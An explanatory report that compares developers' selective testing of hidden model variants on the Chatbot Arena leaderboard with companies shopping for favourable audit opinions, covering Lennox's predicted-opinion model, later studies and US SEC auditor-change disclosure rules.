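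"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a live experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to Arena in March 2025 without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A developer who published the higher score would gain 8.5 points over the average of the two.

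They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the result was not evidence that their true rankings differed. That is correct, but readers who look only at rank will miss it. In 2025, Arena accounted for these margins when assigning ranks. By March 2026 it no longer allowed ties, according to Hays and colleagues, so a few points gained by chance can now move a model up several places.

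### Where the two sides still differ

Arena's main defence is that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, its operators argue that the simulation treats this useful selection as luck. The calculation above supports them as long as the developer releases the variant it tested, which Meta did not do with Llama 4 Maverick.

Even useful selection can distort a ranking if only some developers can do it. In the example, a developer with one attempt and no other way to tell its variants apart would enter a model that was on average 38 points weaker than its rival's. Singh and colleagues say only a few developers seem to have known they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. Arena says that any developer may test as many as its capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has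 been public since March 2024. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the existing version had not made this clear.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Arena sells evaluation services, though LMArena has promised to treat all publicly released models the same regardless of commercial interest.

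Another disagreement is over how long the lucky part of a score lasts. Arena says it disappears as new votes arrive. That is true in the long run, but it can take a while if Arena pools old and new votes. A model with 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 from after its release would then keep about 60% of its initial luck. Much of the attention a new model gets probably comes before the luck disappears.

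Private tests also give developers data to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased their private variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 500 Arena prompts. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI judge decided these comparisons, so they don't show what human voters would have preferred. If training on Arena data also improves results with human voters, a series of private tests could raise a developer's score even if the developer never picked a lucky result.

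### The rules in 2026

In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the chosen model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena adopted a broader rule on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Any model that Arena tested anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes", with no number given.

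Arena updated its full policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, on April 30, 2026. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same rules on private testing. Those rules fall well short of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retraction | Arena shares scores of unreleased models privately, and the developer can withdraw a model during testing |
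| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per developer | Developers may test several variants, with no limit except system capacity |
| Disclose how many variants the developer tested | No requirement |
| List all models removed from the leaderboard | Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired |

The rules are stricter for public models. Once Arena starts testing one, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A developer who wants early access testing to produce a score at launch must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. That rule addresses the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, but a developer can still test 27 variants, release one and say nothing about the other 26. The unpublished scores resemble the preliminary credit ratings that bond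 issuers could get without investors seeing them.

Arena has a reason not to publish them, since its leaderboard is meant to list models people can use. But it could publish the number of variants without ranking any unavailable model.

### What a reader can do without the count

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on a different site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed tests. Of these, 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had tested only one variant.

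The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which is significant for a single attempt. It would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair's scores had a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta on Arena, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69. After Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, these figures became 8 variants and a correlation of 0.85. Only the developer knows how many variants there were and how similar they are. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number, along with a record showing that they fixed their list of candidates before seeing any results.

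A developer can also get extra attempts openly, by listing near-copies of one model. Hays and colleagues proved that this can raise its chance of first place, because each copy collects its own votes and so gives the developer another chance at a high score. In their remedy, each developer ranks its own models, and if the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them. Suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, both get 1052. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, both keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is the one A earned, so it gains nothing by adding B. This works only if the developer submits its ranking before it sees the votes.

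### Changing the model or changing the judge

Publishing only the best of 27 scores inflates the result, whether the scores come from 27 models or 27 judges. A developer who tries 27 models usually ends up with a better one, but trying 27 judges leaves the system unchanged, so none of the increase in score reflects a better system.

New data also helps more on Arena than in verdict shopping. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but a lenient judge will probably be just as lenient with new outputs.

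## Lennox's predicted-opinion test of audit clients

Companies that sell shares to the public hire an outside auditor to give an opinion on whether their accounts present their finances fairly. A company that expects a bad opinion can look for a different auditor, and researchers have tried since at least 1982 to find out whether companies do this. This is hard to study because there is no record of the opinion a company would have received from an auditor it did not hire, whereas Chatbot Arena has the scores of the private models that Meta never published.

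Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated the missing opinion with a predicted-opinion model. The model uses the records of many companies to calculate how likely each one was to get a bad opinion if it kept its auditor, and how likely if it switched. Lennox could then check whether companies tended to make the choice that made a bad opinion less likely.

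### Audit opinions and the choice of auditor

Most audit opinions are favourable. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) sorted 19,273 opinions on US companies from the late 1990s. In about 87%, the auditor approved the accounts without comment, and in another 6% it added only a harmless remark, such as a note that an accounting rule had changed. Lennox classed the other 1,321, about 7%, as "modified", meaning unfavourable. Of these, 1,175 were going-concern opinions, in which the auditor states substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over the coming year. Only 24 were either qualified opinions, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, or refusals to give any opinion.

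An auditor who doubts that a company will survive must consider management's plans for fixing the problem, and issues a going-concern opinion if the doubt remains. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024) note in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* that this decision takes professional judgement, so a company at risk may look for an auditor who will judge it differently. Lennox cites research linking unfavourable opinions to falling share prices and trouble raising capital, and suggests that executives may also lose pay or their jobs as a result.

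A company picks and pays its own auditor. In the United States, managers largely ran this relationship until the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee, a group of board members, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor, as Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) explain in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, but it also has a reason to be strict, because it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if the company fails soon after a clean opinion.

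### The early results

In one of the first studies, published in 1982, Chow and Rice found that companies with bad opinions changed auditors more often than others did. But according to Desai and colleagues, companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no less likely to get another one than companies that stayed. Krishnan (1994) and Krishnan and Stephens (1995) also found no general improvement after a switch. Smith (1986) examined 139 switches that followed bad opinions and suspected opinion shopping in only five.

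These results could mean that companies were not shopping, or that they were trying and auditors would not cooperate. Lennox argued that companies might well be shopping successfully, and that the researchers' comparison could not detect it.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that have just received a bad opinion and whose finances are still getting worse, 70 would get another bad opinion if they all kept their auditors. They all switch instead, and 55 get another bad opinion. Some healthier companies that also had a bad opinion keep their auditors, and 55% of them get another. A researcher who compares the two groups finds no difference, although switching spared 15 companies a bad opinion.

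The relevant comparison is between the new auditor's opinion and the one the old auditor would have given the same company this year. Last year's opinion is a poor substitute because the company's condition changes, and the auditor's view of it may change too. According to Choi and colleagues, Krishnan's 1994 study also found that companies that switched auditors had faced stricter ones than companies that stayed. Shoppers should therefore differ from other companies in the opinion their old auditor was about to give, which last year's opinion does not fully reveal.

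A comparison limited to companies that switched auditors also leaves out any company that considered switching, concluded that a new auditor would be no more lenient, and stayed. Desai and colleagues describe such companies as having shopped without switching. Lennox found strong evidence of shopping in his British data when he included the companies that kept their auditors, but none when he left them out.

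### The three steps

Lennox wrote the model out again in his 2002 paper, and the equations here follow that version with simpler symbols.

He first estimates how auditors decide. Let M equal 1 if the company gets a modified opinion this year and 0 if it does not. L is last year's opinion, coded in the same way. D equals 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and hired a new one, and 0 if it kept the old one. X stands for a set of facts about the company's condition: its profitability, liquidity, debts, size, growth, stock-market valuation and whether it has defaulted on its bonds. The probability of a modified opinion is then

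Pr(M = 1) = Φ(γ0 + γ1L + γ2X + γ3D + γ4DL + γ5DX).

This equation is a probit model. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lennox estimates the γ coefficients from the data, and a positive one means that the factor makes a modified opinion more likely. The terms containing D measure how new auditors differ from retained ones. γ3 applies to every company that switches, γ4 applies only to those that had a modified opinion last year, and γ5 lets the difference vary with the company's condition. If all three were zero, changing auditors would not affect the opinion, so a company could not get a better one by switching.

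Next, he uses the estimated coefficients to make two predictions for every company, whatever it actually did. Setting D to 0 gives the probability of a modified opinion if it stays, and setting D to 1 gives the probability if it switches:

P_stay = Φ(γ0 + γ1L + γ2X)

P_switch = Φ(γ0 + γ3 + (γ1 + γ4)L + (γ2 + γ5)X).

One of the two predictions covers what the company did. The other estimates the opinion that nobody observed, which is why Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) call this a "what if" framework in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*

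The last step is a second probit model, this time of the company's decision:

Pr(D = 1) = Φ(θ0 + θ1(P_stay − P_switch) + θ2Z).

Z stands for other facts that might lead a company to change auditors, such as its size, profitability and debts, and whether it is growing or shrinking unusually fast. If θ1 is positive, companies are more likely to dismiss their auditors when a new one would probably give a better opinion, and Lennox concludes that they are shopping. If companies ignore the likely opinion, θ1 should be near zero. Choi and colleagues and Desai and colleagues subtract the two probabilities in the opposite order, so in their papers a negative coefficient indicates shopping.

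### One company worked through

Suppose the first equation gives a company a 0.70 probability of a modified opinion if it keeps its auditor and 0.55 if it switches. The difference, P_stay − P_switch, is 0.15. Switching would reduce the company's risk, so switching fits the shopping pattern and staying counts against it. For a second company, with probabilities of 0.30 if it stays and 0.40 if it switches, the difference is −0.10, so staying fits the pattern.

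The first company would probably get a bad opinion even if it switched auditors. A before-and-after comparison would then show two bad opinions and suggest the switch was futile, even though it had improved the company's odds. The predicted-opinion model uses those odds, so it does not depend on how this one audit turned out.

Some versions of the test replace each probability with a yes-or-no prediction. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would predict a modified opinion for the first company whether it kept or switched auditors, and the difference would be zero. Using the probabilities preserves the 15-point advantage.

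The test relies on thousands of decisions because one company's result can't establish its motive. The company might have switched auditors to save money and improved its odds of a favorable opinion by accident. If companies choose auditors for reasons unrelated to the opinion they expect, their decisions should show no relation to the predicted difference.

### Britain and the United States

Lennox's 2000 paper applied the test to British companies from 1988 to 1994. He found that these companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. The predicted difference in opinions was a highly significant predictor of which companies changed auditors.

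Earlier American studies had found no evidence of shopping. Shopping might be harder in the United States, where companies had to disclose changes of auditor in more detail than in Britain, or the researchers' method might have missed it. Lennox's 2002 paper applied the British method to American data to test which explanation was right. The sample covered 1996 to 1998 and had 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed its auditor. Lennox left out auditors who resigned, since shopping concerns the company's decisions.

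The estimate of θ1 was 1.77, about 6.7 standard errors above zero. If a company had a 4.3% chance of dismissing its auditor, the sample average, when both auditors were equally likely to give a bad opinion, a difference of 0.15, like the invented company's, would raise that chance to about 7.3%. So even companies with a good deal to gain usually kept their auditors. The result supports the view that the earlier studies missed shopping because of their method, although those studies also covered earlier years.

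Lennox labelled 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%) as shopping because the predicted probability of a modified opinion was higher with the old auditor than with the new one. Switching lowered that probability by an average of 18 percentage points for these companies and raised it by an average of 1.7 points for the other 686. Across all the dismissals, the average reduction was only about 1.6 points, which is one reason studies that treated switchers as a single group found so little.

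### Everything turns on last year's opinion

In the American model, Lennox first let the effect of a new auditor vary with each measure of a company's condition. None of these differences was statistically significant, so he dropped them, which sets γ5 to zero. The remaining terms for new auditors are γ3, estimated at 0.17, and γ4, estimated at −0.85. A switch therefore adds 0.17 to the number inside Φ for a company with a clean opinion last year and subtracts 0.68 for a company with a modified one.

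The table gives the predictions that Lennox's published coefficients produce for four invented companies. The middling companies are at the median on every financial measure. The weak ones are in the bottom tenth for profitability, liquidity, size and growth, and in the top tenth for debt. None has defaulted on its bonds.

| Company | Opinion last year | Chance of a modified opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches |
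| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middling | Clean | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Middling | Modified | 31% | 12% |
| Weak | Clean | 33% | 40% |
| Weak | Modified | 95% | 83% |

In this version of the model, switching helps every company that had a modified opinion the previous year and hurts every company that had a clean one. The 142 dismissals that Lennox attributes to shopping are therefore the dismissals by companies with a modified opinion the previous year. Choi and colleagues keep the terms that γ5 covers, so their version can make opposite predictions for two companies that had the same opinion the previous year.

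The American finding combines two simpler ones. Companies with a modified opinion were more likely to dismiss their auditors, as Chow and Rice had also found. Those that did were less likely to get another modified opinion than companies in similar financial condition that kept theirs, a difference the early studies had failed to detect. Opinion shopping would likely produce both patterns, but each could have another cause.

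A manager might dismiss an auditor out of anger at a bad opinion, with no plan to get a better one. Lennox's second equation would count this as shopping, because it does not include last year's opinion as a separate reason for dismissal. Adding last year's opinion would help to distinguish anger from calculation, but θ1 would then be estimated from differences among companies that had the same opinion last year. In the table, switching makes a difference of 19 points for the middling company with a modified opinion and 12 points for the weak one. The same −0.68 applies to both, and the effects differ only because the curve Φ is steepest in the middle. A result that depended on that difference would be convincing only if the curve had the right shape.

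The 17% share probably also overstates opinion shopping. About 7% of the companies in the sample received a modified opinion in a given year, so roughly 7% of dismissals would have met Lennox's definition of shopping even if dismissals had nothing to do with opinions. Financial trouble would account for some of the remaining 10 or so percentage points, because it makes companies more likely both to get bad opinions and to change auditors.

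### Differences the accounts do not show

The test depends on comparing companies that switched auditors with similar companies that did not. Lennox can match them on profitability, debt and the other variables in X, but managers and auditors know things that are not in the accounts, such as whether a company is close to securing a loan or about to lose its largest customer.

If the companies that switch have better hidden prospects than those that stay, their audit opinions will improve even if new auditors are no more lenient. This could easily happen. Desai and colleagues note that new auditors may be unwilling to risk lawsuits by giving a clean opinion to a company that has just had a going-concern opinion. If auditors accept mainly the troubled clients that look healthier on closer inspection, switchers will get fewer modified opinions than their published accounts would predict. This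 difference would appear in the model as an effect of new auditors in general, so the model would overstate what a typical company could gain by switching.

The bias could also go the other way. A company that knows its position is worse than its accounts suggest has the strongest reason to leave an auditor who has noticed. Its hidden problems would make new auditors look stricter than they are, so the test would understate the gain from shopping. We cannot tell from the accounts alone which effect is larger.

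Forced changes of auditor would give better evidence of how new auditors' opinions differ from those of old ones. When an audit firm collapses, as Arthur Andersen did after the Enron scandal, its clients have to find new auditors whatever their prospects. The problem is smaller for AI judges, because someone can run the rejected judge on the same outputs and see its verdict.

Lennox converts each financial measure into a rank between 0 and 1 because the raw figures include extreme values. He then assumes that each step up the ranking has the same effect inside Φ. If the risk of a going-concern opinion climbs steeply only among the weakest few per cent of companies, the model will misestimate it for those companies. They are also among the most likely to change auditors, so some of the error could look like a difference between new auditors and old ones.

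### Other reasons for changing auditors

Companies change auditors for many reasons besides the audit opinion. *Auditor changes and tendering* studied 12 British listed companies that had recently changed auditors or invited bids for the work. Interviews with their finance directors showed that fees did not necessarily dominate the decision. Changes within the company, the staffing of the audit, and the auditor's professionalism and competence mattered more.

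Other motives make θ1 harder to measure but don't bias it if they are unrelated to the predicted difference in opinions. Bias comes from motives that are stronger in companies with modified opinions. For instance, a company short of cash is more likely to get a going-concern opinion and also has more reason to want a cheaper audit. Lennox controls for financial condition in Z but has no data on fees.

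Lennox checked the reasons companies gave for dismissing their auditors, but only 163 of the 828 dismissals came with one. The most common was the wish for lower fees, which 55 companies mentioned. When he removed these 163 cases, θ1 fell only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. Companies that fitted the shopping pattern were no more or less likely than others to give a reason. These findings make fees a less likely explanation for the result but don't rule them out, because four-fifths of the companies gave no reason and some of them may also have wanted to save money.

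The timing of the dismissals also supports Lennox's interpretation. Those he labelled as shopping came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. He suggests that shoppers may wait until they are fairly sure what the old auditor will decide, spend longer looking for a compliant replacement, or want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. But a company in financial trouble may also take longer to find any auditor willing to take it on.

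Among companies with audit committees, the committees approved 38% of the dismissals labelled as shopping and 65% of the others. A committee that did not approve a dismissal may have objected or taken no part. Lennox found no sign that committees met less often when the predicted gain from switching was larger, so objections are the more likely explanation. This pattern is harder to explain by financial trouble alone than the other one, since committee members had inside knowledge of why the company was dismissing its auditor.

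The test can also miss successful pressure on auditors, because its model measures choices between auditors and not what companies gain by threatening to switch. A company that threatens to leave may get a clean opinion and then stay. In the data, it is indistinguishable from any other satisfied client, and its clean opinion lowers the estimated risk of an unfavorable opinion for similar companies that stay.

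### Lenient new auditors or stubborn old ones

A positive θ1 doesn't show that the new auditor was wrong. In the American estimates, a modified opinion last year adds 2.07 to the number inside Φ if the company keeps its auditor and 1.22 if it switches, so a retained auditor is more likely than a new one to give another modified opinion. This might be because retained auditors know the company well and its problems are real, or because they are slow to withdraw a warning that no longer applies.

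Lennox's own work partly supports each view. Lennox (1999), in *The Accuracy and Incremental Information Content of Audit Reports in Predicting Bankruptcy*, studied 976 British companies and found that auditors' strong tendency to repeat the previous year's opinion made their reports less accurate. A company that leaves such an auditor may get a more accurate opinion. But Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, concluded that switching itself made reports less accurate, because new auditors knew less about the company. Lennox also found that managers switched auditors to avoid qualified reports, but did not think this necessarily harmed investors.

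Choi and colleagues describe two motives for switching auditors that Lennox's test can't distinguish. A company may switch "for a different view", because it sincerely thinks its auditor is too pessimistic and another competent auditor would disagree. Or it may switch "for impaired independence", to find an auditor who will give in to pressure. Either way, the company leaves an auditor who would probably have given it a bad opinion for one who probably won't, and θ1 is positive. Telling the motives apart requires evidence from after the switch, such as whether the company later had to correct its accounts.

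## Later studies of partners, offices and going-concern opinions

Since 2000, researchers have applied the predicted-opinion model to other countries, other kinds of opinion and personnel changes within a single audit firm. Most found opinion shopping. Several also followed companies after the switch to see whether the new auditor was more accurate or more compliant, and reached different conclusions.

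### Committee members who left

Lennox's 2002 study also examined turnover on audit committees. Of the 828 companies that dismissed their auditors, 684 had audit committees, and about 24% of committee members left during the year of the dismissal. Independent members left more often when the committee had probably disapproved of a dismissal that fitted the shopping pattern. In these cases, committee members with ties to management and directors who were not on the committee did not leave significantly more often. Either the independent members resigned in protest or managers removed them, and both would leave a weaker committee for the next dispute.

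Disapproval here is an estimate, since some committees that did not approve a dismissal had probably taken no part in it. Companies disclosed nothing about their committees' views when they kept their auditors, so the study can't identify committees that blocked a dismissal or show how often committees prevent shopping.

### Going-concern opinions after 2002

Results from the 1990s might no longer hold after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found no shopping for going-concern opinions in 11,361 US company-years from 2005 to 2011, but did find shopping for audit opinions before the Act. But Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, found that distressed US companies did shop successfully. Desai and colleagues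 found the same among distressed companies from 2004 to 2015, and shopping was more common among those that moved to auditors outside the "Big 4", the four largest audit firms.

Differences between the samples probably explain the conflict. Newton and colleagues studied clients of the Big 4, which were larger, more profitable and less risky than the average listed company. Only 91 of their observations followed a going-concern opinion. At the sample's overall dismissal rate of 2.8%, two or three of those companies would have dismissed their auditors, far too few to reveal a pattern.

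They mainly studied a different opinion, on whether a company's internal controls would catch serious errors in its accounts. They did find shopping for that opinion, concentrated in cities where audit firms competed closely and in the 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year. Their main measure showed no shopping in the 237 earlier dismissals. This fits Lennox's finding that shoppers dismiss their auditors late.

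The going-concern study by Chung and colleagues covered 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies that had lost money or had negative operating cash flow. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), the study's model classed 57% of companies as shoppers. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after a new federal regulator began overseeing auditors, and then returned to its earlier level.

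### Shopping by keeping a lenient auditor

The 57% includes companies that never changed auditors, since keeping a lenient auditor can also be shopping. The model counts a company as a shopper if it chose whichever option, staying or switching, had the lower predicted risk of a bad opinion.

Most companies keep their auditors for ordinary reasons, though, and many will match the prediction by chance. Suppose that 90% of companies stay, that staying is the better choice for 60%, and that the two are independent. Then 54% stay when they should and 4% switch when they should, so the model classes 58% as shoppers although none of them shopped. The 57% is therefore not a usable estimate of how common shopping is.

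The gap between 16% and 28% has a similar weakness as evidence of shopping. A company that received a going-concern opinion last year and kept its auditor will often count as a non-shopper and is also likely to receive another such opinion, so some gap would appear even if no company shopped.

Newton and colleagues tested retention more carefully. They looked only at companies that stood to gain by keeping their auditor, and tested whether those with more to gain were more likely to do so. On their main measure, they were, but only where competition among auditors was strong.

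Shopping by retention looked harmless in the going-concern study. Shoppers later corrected their published accounts more often than other companies, but the American Accounting Association reports that the difference came entirely from those that had switched auditors. The researchers suggest that new auditors give in more easily than established ones because they have not yet recovered the cost of taking on the client. Alternatively, most of the companies labelled as shopping by retention may not have been shopping at all, which would hide any harm done by the few that were.

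Evidence from Korea conflicts with this. From 2000, companies on Korea's main stock exchange had to keep an auditor for three years at a time, and from 2006 they could keep the same one for no more than six years. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) used data from 2000 to 2009 to predict what these companies would have preferred, based on the choices of companies that were free to keep or change auditors. Among companies that had to keep their auditors, those predicted to want to keep them anyway received more clean opinions. They also had more accounting irregularities and were more likely to keep the same auditor after the obligation ended. Companies that had to change auditors gained nothing when they were predicted to want the change.

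The paper calls this "disguised opinion shopping", which is a stretch because the companies had no legal choice, although they had picked these auditors at the start of each three-year term. The result is fairly good evidence that a lenient auditor can do harm by staying, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Changing the partner

A client can also press its audit firm to take a particular person off its account. Enron's managers pressed Arthur Andersen to remove Carl Bass, one of the firm's in-house accounting experts, after he questioned some of Enron's accounting. In China, the partners in charge of an audit sign the report, so Chen and colleagues could see when a firm replaced one before the rotation rules required it. In 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, they found that companies successfully shopped for partners this way.

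Clients that provided more of the audit firm's income were more likely to shop successfully. Success was less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, presumably because its partners have more of their own money at risk. Companies that shopped successfully also had lower earnings quality, meaning their reported profits were a less reliable guide to how the business was doing.

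Chen and colleagues then compared the partners' records. Where a company's opinion improved after the change, the incoming partner was significantly more likely to issue clean opinions than the outgoing one. This comparison tests for leniency in the partners themselves, so the evidence doesn't rest only on a prediction about the client. *Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* found the same practice in China with opinions on internal controls. It was associated with lower earnings quality and more "tunnelling", in which controlling shareholders divert a company's assets to themselves.

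### False alarms and missed failures

A greater tendency to issue clean opinions may be a fault or a merit, depending on which companies get them. Researchers tell which it is by counting an auditor's errors. A Type I error is an unwarranted going-concern opinion, which in practice means one given to a company that survives. A Type II error is a clean opinion given to a company that then goes bankrupt, which corresponds to a false negative by an AI judge.

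The table shows three invented auditors, each examining the same 1,000 distressed companies, of which 50 will fail within the year.

| Auditor | Going-concern opinions | Survivors warned about (Type I rate) | Failures missed (Type II rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 280 | 240 of 950 (25%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Lenient | 160 | 132 of 950 (14%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| More accurate | 160 | 118 of 950 (12%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

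A company improves its chance of a clean opinion by the same amount whichever of the other two auditors it switches to, and the predicted-opinion model would treat the two moves alike. The two auditors' Type I rates also barely differ, so only their missed failures show which one is lenient.

Strictness can mislead in the same way. *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of how an auditor's home state affects its going-concern opinions, found that auditors more likely to issue them made more Type I errors but no fewer Type II errors. Desai and colleagues cite research in which the share of bankrupt companies that had received a warning rose from 40% before Enron's collapse to 70% after it. That increase could mean that auditors got better at spotting failures, or just that they warned more companies.

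Both measures are rough. A going-concern opinion expresses doubt about a company's survival but doesn't predict failure, so a company with a 40% chance of failing deserves one even though it will probably survive. The opinion can also contribute to a failure by frightening lenders. Still, bankruptcy gives researchers an event to check the opinion against. An AI reply that a judge has passed as safe seldom leads to such a clear outcome, so someone has to read the reply to check the verdict.

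### Evidence of harm

Chung and colleagues found more Type II errors among shoppers. Of 142 companies in their study that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, against 19% of the others. These raw figures have the same weakness as the 16% and 28%, since non-shoppers were more likely to have had a warning the year before. But the excess of missed failures was clear among shoppers that had switched and not among those that had stayed. Corrected accounts, the other measure of a bad audit, show the same split.

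In an earlier paper on 30,333 US company-years, the same four researchers found that companies that switched auditors to shop for a favorable opinion also paid their new auditors more. Choi and colleagues interpreted the extra fee as payment for a compromised audit, but it could also be what any careful auditor would charge a risky client.

DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, examined 1,809 auditor switches by 1,528 US companies between 2004 and 2015. They counted the times managers raised profits by changing an accounting estimate, such as how long a machine will last. This happened in 2.0% of company-years before a switch, and the rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher afterwards. Changes that managers had not chosen, such as those made after a lawsuit settled, showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that the companies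 were just going through an eventful period.

Companies that raised their profits this way after a switch were more likely to have to lower them later, and their shares did worse. DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors went along with the managers or were too new to notice. The result for investors is much the same either way, but the remedies differ. Penalties might deter a complicit auditor, while a new one needs more time and information.

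*The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* extends the concern to companies that already had favourable opinions. Companies with aggressive accounting often continued it after changing auditors, which suggests that some had been seeking freedom in their accounting choices more than an opinion.

### Office switches that look informative

The main evidence on the other side comes from companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, applied the model to US data from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies did avoid going-concern opinions by switching offices. But success was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy. Successful companies tended to choose offices with low Type I error rates, and their earnings quality was better afterwards than that of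 unsuccessful ones. The researchers conclude that the successful companies were mainly looking for an auditor who understood them better.

In Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, Hou gives the example of a financial company in Alberta that appointed an auditor in Toronto because it expected more expertise there. An earlier version of the research, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found a stronger effect for moves involving larger offices and industry specialists, which fits the explanation that companies switch offices for expertise.

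The low Type I rates are weaker support than they seem, because a lenient office would also have them, as the table shows. The health of the companies is stronger evidence, because a clean opinion for a company in little danger of failing is probably correct, whatever the reason for the move.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of harm because the auditors faced different risks. A large American audit firm is responsible for a missed failure whichever office signed the report, so it has good reason to stop clients from choosing a lenient office. In the going-concern study, the companies that switched to shop tended to go to smaller audit firms, which had less reputation to protect and less money to lose in court. The Chinese partners worked within one firm, as the American offices did, but Chen and colleagues note that auditors in China faced little risk of lawsuits and that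 their firms had weak quality control. Shopping is probably most harmful where auditors risk little by giving a wrong clean opinion.

### Groups of companies and single companies

Jong-Hag Choi, who worked on the going-concern study, told the American Accounting Association that regulators and sophisticated investors can use the model to identify companies that switched auditors after shopping. The model is not reliable enough for that, because about 50 of the 142 dismissals that Lennox labelled as shopping probably fitted the pattern by coincidence, and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest.

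An investigator trying to establish that a particular company shopped would need to know what it asked prospective auditors, what they answered and what its directors wrote to each other at the time. The model is better suited to comparing markets or years and to finding auditors that deserve a closer look. In the going-concern study, the audit firms and offices that most often took on companies that shopped by switching auditors also tended to do worse audits for their other clients.

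## US disclosure rules for companies that change auditors

When a US public company changes auditors, it must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which makes the report public. The report includes some information useful for investigating opinion shopping. Companies file it on Form 8-K, which is for news that can't wait for the next quarterly report. Item 4.01 of the form requires the report, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what it must contain.

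### What the company must report

The company has four business days to file after its auditor resigns, declines reappointment or loses the job, according to Perkins Coie's *Auditors*, a law firm's guide. Another law firm's guide, Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, stresses that there are no exceptions, even for a company about to publish its annual report. The filing has to cover:

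- How and when the engagement ended. The company must say whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, but it does not have to say why.
- Unfavourable opinions from the past two years. Staff guidance from the SEC treats a going-concern paragraph as one of these.
- Whether the audit committee approved the change, or the full board if there is no committee.
- Disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the audit itself during the past two financial years and the months since. A disagreement counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the two sides not settled it.
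- "Reportable events", such as a warning from the auditor that it can no longer rely on what managers tell it.
- Earlier consultations with the new auditor about how to account for a specific transaction, or about the opinion it might give.

The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the filing. The letter can arrive up to ten business days after the filing, and it also becomes public. SEC (2008) guidance requires the company to disclose if the auditor declines to write one. The letter is the main check on the company's version of events, because the former auditor no longer depends on the company for fees. But the letter only has to address what the company wrote, and an auditor that wants to avoid a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer more.

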